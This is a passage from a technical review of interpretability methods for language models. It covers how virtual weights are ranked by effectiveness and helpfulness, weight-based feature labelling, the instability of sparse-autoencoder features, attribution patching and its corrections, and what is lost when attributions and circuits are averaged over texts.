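effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p · (1 − p)]

The average covers about 537 million tokens of text. With w = 2 and s = 1, a weight to a token has an effectiveness of 0.5 if the token's probability is 0.5, but only about 0.002 if the probability is 0.001, because other parts of the model have already made the token very unlikely.

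Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For the same kind of weight,

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p · (1 − e^(−s·w))) + s · w if the token is correct]

The s · w term applies only where the target token comes next. If that token never comes next and w is positive, only the logarithm term remains. This term is negative whenever the source is active, so the weight can only make the predictions worse.

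The model contains such a weight, from "IN" to "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, and the model correctly predicts "E" after the "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths nearly always outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down and puts "T" and "E" at the top, both plausible continuations of "IN" in capitals.

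Raw weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the opening bytes of Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

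A feature for line breaks in computer code shows why inhibition matters. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost exactly cancels their variation, leaving a roughly constant input. The weight from the line-break token is small. The feature's strongest negative weights, which are among its most effective, come from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature off for spaces and tabs. Turner and colleagues could detect this because they recalculated the feature's activation without each weight, including on tokens where the feature was off. The same calculation would have revealed the effect of R in the table above.

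In a sample of 1,111 weights, those with moderate effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones, and only those with the very highest effectiveness were all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

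| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Removing 70 per cent of the weights undid about 0.2 per cent of that improvement. Removing weights by size instead was far more damaging. Keeping only 1 per cent of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, damaged the predictions badly.

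The remaining model is still too large to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Some of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of millions of the weights are clearly helpful. But about 2.4 per cent of the weights, or 8 million, account for 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent, or 45 million, account for 99 per cent. These totals add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

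Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would need fewer connections. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* trains for sparse connections from the start by making each feature depend on only a few earlier ones. But a simpler set of connections may not be the one the original model uses.

### A case for reading weights

Most software for labelling features shows another language model the texts on which a feature is most active and asks for a description. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, introduced WeightLens, which starts from the weights instead:

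1. Find the tokens with unusually large weights to the feature, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to it, and add the tokens that describe those features.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.

Across about 250 features per layer, these descriptions matched or outperformed descriptions based on texts. They were generally clearer and better at predicting what would activate a feature, but they did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on inputs that fit the description. This suggests that many features also depend on context, which WeightLens can't detect. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B.

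WeightLens selects only extreme weights and then tests them, so it can work even if interference is widespread. The direct weights from "IN" in the one-layer model are roughly normally distributed, with a median size about a third of the largest, so a weight like the one to "utions" would probably fail the first step. WeightLens can also list the output tokens a feature promotes, but the third step does not test these tokens, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that they may be noisy.

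For features that depend on context, the same researchers use CircuitLens, which does need texts. It computes which earlier tokens contributed to a feature through attention, hides the rest, and groups texts in which similar components contributed. Hiding the irrelevant words showed that one feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to references to something already mentioned, although it had appeared to respond to unrelated people and objects. With 24 million tokens of text, CircuitLens produced descriptions competitive with those from a standard method that used 2.3 billion. More data still improved its results, and adding the WeightLens tokens made it less sensitive to the choice of dataset.

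Liu and Deng (2026) tested weights more directly in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by removing features. They looked for SAE features whose decoder weights point to a coherent group of output tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed each chosen feature on the text where it was most active and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active on the same token and had decoder weights of similar overall size. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature.

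Liu and Deng found similar results for weights that predict which tokens a later attention layer will attend to. These experiments show that clear patterns in the weights can predict real effects. But the experiments used features with unusually clear patterns, on texts that activated them strongly, so they don't show that an ordinary large weight matters on ordinary text.

### Whether the features are the right units

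A virtual weight can be exact and still connect badly chosen features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs twice on the same models and compared their features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the other run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The mismatch arose because each SAE used a different set of features to reconstruct a single direction with enormous activations. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Without such a correction, the virtual weights of the features that look most important may reflect one training run of the SAE more than the language model.

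Transcoders may also be closer to the original neurons than they appear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) rebuilt the decoder weights of two features that respond to the word "red", using the decoder weights of a few neurons for each. Such features can still be useful, because several neurons with mixed meanings may combine into one clear concept.

A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP layer's outputs through a different computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the test prompts. They therefore add the transcoders' errors back when they study a single prompt. When they disturbed the corrected replacement and the original model, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their responses became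 less similar over further layers.

The choice of units is a problem even without transcoders. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that the weights alone allow many ways to divide weight matrices into simple components, so they use the model's activations to choose one. They score the connection between two components by multiplying a product of weights by an average of how active the components are together, the same form as ERA.

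### When averaging over text repairs the weights

Averaging over text works best when the main problem is unused connections. ERA gives a weight a score of zero if its two features are never active together, and computing it for many pairs takes modest compute. Effectiveness agrees closely with expected attribution in the one-layer model, so ERA should be a reasonable first filter in larger models. Inhibition needs a separate check, because ERA averages over tokens where the target is active and so misses what keeps the target off.

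Averages of activations alone can't show whether a weight helps the model predict. That requires the correct next tokens and, for many connections, running the model again without the weight. This takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues did it only for samples of weights, even in their tiny model. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs.

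The texts must also include the situations in which a connection matters. If a sample contains no text on which two features are active together, ERA treats their connection as interference and removes it, even if it controls an important response to a rare request. An analyst can collect examples of such requests, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition, and compute the average on those.

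## What is lost when language-model attributions are averaged over texts?

Averaging attributions over many texts helps filter out connections that a language model never uses. But an average can lose the direction of a feature's effect or hide that the model handles some texts differently from others. Researchers can check for these losses by changing a feature inside the model and measuring the effect on the output.

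### Checking averaged scores by intervention

Xie and Al-Moubayed made this check in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The texts were single-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the features were the 32,768 learned by a sparse autoencoder at layer 7. The researchers first trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the feature activations at its last token. The linear probe was 76 per cent accurate. The nonlinear probe, which had 32 ReLU units and used only 116 of the more common features, was about 74 per cent accurate.

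They explained each probe's output with SHAP values, integrated gradients and gradient × input, using the average activations in 100 training sentences as the baseline. A feature's global SHAP score was the signed mean of its SHAP values over 2,000 other sentences.

To measure causal effects, they set a feature in GPT-2 itself to zero (ablation) or increased its activation (steering), then recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". A score predicts importance if features with larger absolute scores have larger effects. It predicts direction if the signed scores correlate with the signed effects. The table gives rank correlations across the 116 features under steering. Results in bold remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

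| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (identical) | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Nonlinear | Norm of first-layer weights | −0.011 | (no sign) |

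The attribution methods' scores correlated much more strongly with one another than with the effects measured in GPT-2. In the nonlinear probe, rank correlations for absolute scores were 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, but at most 0.28 with the measured effects. The linear probe's raw weights best predicted the direction of the effects, while the averaged attributions did no better than chance.

Some of the mismatch may arise because GPT-2 relies on different features from the linear probe when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". The weak correlations are a reason not to treat a probe's attributions as a guide to the language model, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribes the probe, since SHAP values are exact for a linear probe.

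When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test on ten random draws of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction across all the draws. The average correlations were 0.264 between SHAP and importance and 0.320 between probe weights and direction in the linear case. These were fairly close to those for all 116 features, so the small draws probably lacked statistical power.

### Local scores against the average

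Xie and Al-Moubayed then ablated features in 100 sentences. For each sentence, they took the 20 features with the highest absolute local SHAP values and the 20 with the highest absolute global scores. They compared how well the local and global scores matched the effects of ablation in that sentence, first for all of these features and then only for those active in the sentence.

| Probe | Features compared | Property | Local | Global |
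|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Importance | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | All | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | Active only | Importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Active only | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear | All | Importance | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Nonlinear | All | Direction | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Nonlinear | Active only | Importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Nonlinear | Active only | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

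With all the features included, local scores predicted importance far better, simply because they reflect which features are active. Many globally important features are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, just as setting x3 to zero changes nothing in sample A of the example network.

Among active features, local scores lost their advantage on importance. The difference between local and global scores was not significant for the linear probe, and the global score was clearly better for the nonlinear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that averaging preserves information about which features matter consistently. Local scores were still better on direction with both probes, although they correlated only weakly with it.

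Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of each change. In 100 pairs, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. After an insertion, local and global SHAP scores both ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After a deletion, the figures were only 52 per cent for local scores and 51 per cent for global ones. GPT-2's output still moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletions, so they suspect that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

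### Why the average loses direction

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the loss. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value in one sentence is

SHAP(i) = w(i) · (x(i) − μ(i))

where w(i) is the probe's weight, x(i) is the feature's activation and μ(i) is its mean activation in the 100 baseline sentences. The signed mean over the evaluation sentences is therefore

global score(i) = w(i) · (mean of x(i) − μ(i))

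The two sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so both means estimate the same quantity and differ only by sampling error. If the errors are symmetric, this difference is as likely to reverse the sign of the weight as to preserve it.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the evaluation sentences. If its mean in the baseline sentences is 0.53, its global score is 2 · (0.50 − 0.53) = −0.06. If the baseline mean is 0.47, the score is +0.06. In a sentence where the activation is 3, the feature's local score is about +5 with either baseline. The sign of the global score therefore depends on a small difference between the two means, which would explain why the weights predicted direction in the steering test but the averaged attributions did not. The nonlinear probe has nearly the same problem, since signed SHAP values average to exactly zero when the explained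 examples also serve as the baselines.

The size of a global score can still be informative. Sampling error tends to be larger for features whose activations vary more, so a large absolute score often indicates a large weight, a variable activation, or both. Xie and Al-Moubayed also steered features by larger amounts when their typical activations were larger, which may explain some of the correlation with importance.

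The global scores in the sentence-by-sentence test had clearly negative correlations with direction, whereas random signs alone would give correlations near zero. One possible reason is that all 100 sentences used the same global scores, so one unlucky set of baseline sentences would affect every result. Rare features may also bias the signs. If a feature has an activation of 10 in one sentence in 100, its true mean is 0.1. A baseline sample that misses the feature underestimates this mean by 0.1, but one that contains it three times overestimates it by 0.2. The largest errors therefore tend to reverse the weight's sign, and the test deliberately included the features with the largest global scores. Repeating the test with several sets of baseline sentences would show how much these explanations matter.

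With a zero baseline, the linear probe's average attribution for each feature would be the feature's weight times its mean activation. These activations are never negative, so the average would keep the weight's sign. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided this baseline because it would make gradient × input zero for every inactive feature.

The measurements cover one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task. The attributions described the last token, while the ablations changed the feature at every token. The exact correlations may not carry over to larger models, but the problem with the baseline doesn't depend on model size.

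### Attribution patching

Researchers can avoid probes by attributing the language model's own output to its components. Activation patching does this directly by swapping in activations from a different text, but it needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token text involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

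Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here, a is the component's activation on the original text, a′ is its activation on the altered text, and M is an output measure, such as the difference between two logits. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, it is gradient × input with the altered text as the baseline.

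The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between a and a′. If M = a² and the activation changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction based on the curvature of M:

correction = ½ · (a′ − a)² · ∂²M/∂a²

Here the correction is ½ · 4 · 2 = 4, which brings the estimate to 8. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate. In this example it is 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. In language models, most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse. Applying the full correction in five steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82 per cent.

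Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the method misses important components. One is saturation in the attention weights, which they fix by recalculating those weights and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

The second occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose these effects are 10 and −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01. To prevent this, they block the gradient through each layer in turn and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

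*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that attribution patching also fails when the output measure is the divergence between the changed and original output distributions. This divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every component. Averaging over more texts would not help, because the estimate is zero on each of them.

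### Cancellation across texts and token positions

A component may raise the logit difference on some texts and lower it on others, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. They use the resulting ranking to choose which components to test by activation patching.

Averaging absolute values overstates small effects when the estimates are noisy. If a component has no effect and its estimates are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, their signed mean is correctly close to zero because positive and negative errors cancel, but their mean absolute value is about 0.8.

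It is often unclear whether a change of sign is real. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) examined EAP-IG, a popular variant that scores the connections between components using gradients averaged between the altered and original texts, as integrated gradients do. Across ten samples, 9.1 per cent of connections in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores on a task about names, as did 6.5 per cent in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The paper treats these changes as a possible sign of noise. Patching some of the connections directly on individual texts would show whether their effects reverse.

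Cancellation can also happen within one text, because a component has a separate activation at each token. If a connection's scores at three positions are 100, −60 and −40, they sum to zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It compared two rankings of the connections. One added absolute scores over positions, and the other added signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. The top 1 per cent of connections differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings. Repeating one method on different subsets of the texts produced a difference of only 3.9 per cent.

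Adding absolute scores can rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. In Haklay and colleagues' test, using the maximum over positions instead of the sum changed 17.5 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent.

They therefore score each position separately when searching for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when all other connections carry altered activations. Their circuits needed far fewer connections to match the model's answers than circuits that ignored position. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position must keep each chosen connection at every token.

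Positions don't correspond across texts of different lengths, so attributions can't be averaged by position. Haklay and colleagues used a language model to label spans that play the same role, so that "war" in one text can correspond to "Black Plague" in another. But they add signed scores within each span and then average them over texts, so positive and negative effects can still cancel.

### Circuits from one text and from many

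A circuit for a single text should in principle explain that text best. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, found that estimation errors can outweigh this advantage. They used the same kind of name prompts in GPT-2 Small and limited each circuit to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. On average, circuits found from individual prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on those prompts. A circuit based on scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance on the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the weaker single-prompt results to noisy gradients and to effects that depend on several connections at once. Averaging reduces the scores of connections that look important only occasionally.

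For explaining one particular question, scores averaged over the question and its paraphrases did no better than scores from the question alone, perhaps because the average gave less weight to connections that only the original wording used. Building a separate circuit from each paraphrase and keeping the one that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original question worked much better. For exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits chosen this way reached a faithfulness of about 0.6 out of 1 with 1.3 per cent of the connections, while circuits from the original question alone needed about 52 per cent to reach that level. A selected circuit might reproduce an answer by coincidence, but in one example 66 connections appeared in every circuit of 500, which suggests a common core.

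Even a faithful average can combine separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared circuits for addition with circuits for entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). It used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5 per cent of connections. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, and one with a faithfulness of 0 does no better than the model with every connection altered.

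| Texts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture worked on both tasks, and 98 per cent of its connections came from the two separate circuits. Averaging kept the parts of both mechanisms but lost the information about which mechanism the model used on which texts.

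The same problem can occur within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did.

One suggestion is to cluster the texts by their individual attributions before averaging. This separated different tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants in the seven hardest pairs. Circuits from the clusters clearly covered different variants in four of those pairs, while circuits from random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering also relies on faithful individual attributions, since errors in them can produce misleading clusters.

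Circuits for individual prompts can reveal what such groups have in common. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, 2024) had already found that GPT-2 Small handles the name task slightly differently when the first two names swap places. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names. One attention head helped to copy the correct name in both clusters but received very different signals. When the correct name came second, the signal marked it as the second item in a pair. An average score for the head would show that it matters but not that its input changes. In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the wording of the prompt instead.

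How much an average leaves out also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for individual texts with the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits. These common units made up a median of 88.6 per cent of each text's circuit under EAP-IG for attention heads and whole MLP layers, compared with 3.9 per cent for single neurons. The larger units were consistent partly because they were general-purpose. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

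The attribution method also made a large difference. EAP-IG and RelP, which uses LRP coefficients instead of gradients, had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same text. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

A model can use the same mechanism even when the circuits extracted from it differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using activation patching to remove connections one at a time and varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each generally worked on the other tokens too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Even repeated searches with equally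 common tokens produced different circuits. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that had learned two separate rules, so they are capable of finding one.

Testing each circuit on the other group's texts therefore gives better evidence than comparing lists of connections. Rai and colleagues have this evidence for seven pairs, in which neither circuit worked on the other variant. Franco and colleagues clustered circuits by their structure, so a similar test would help show whether the two name orders really need different circuits.
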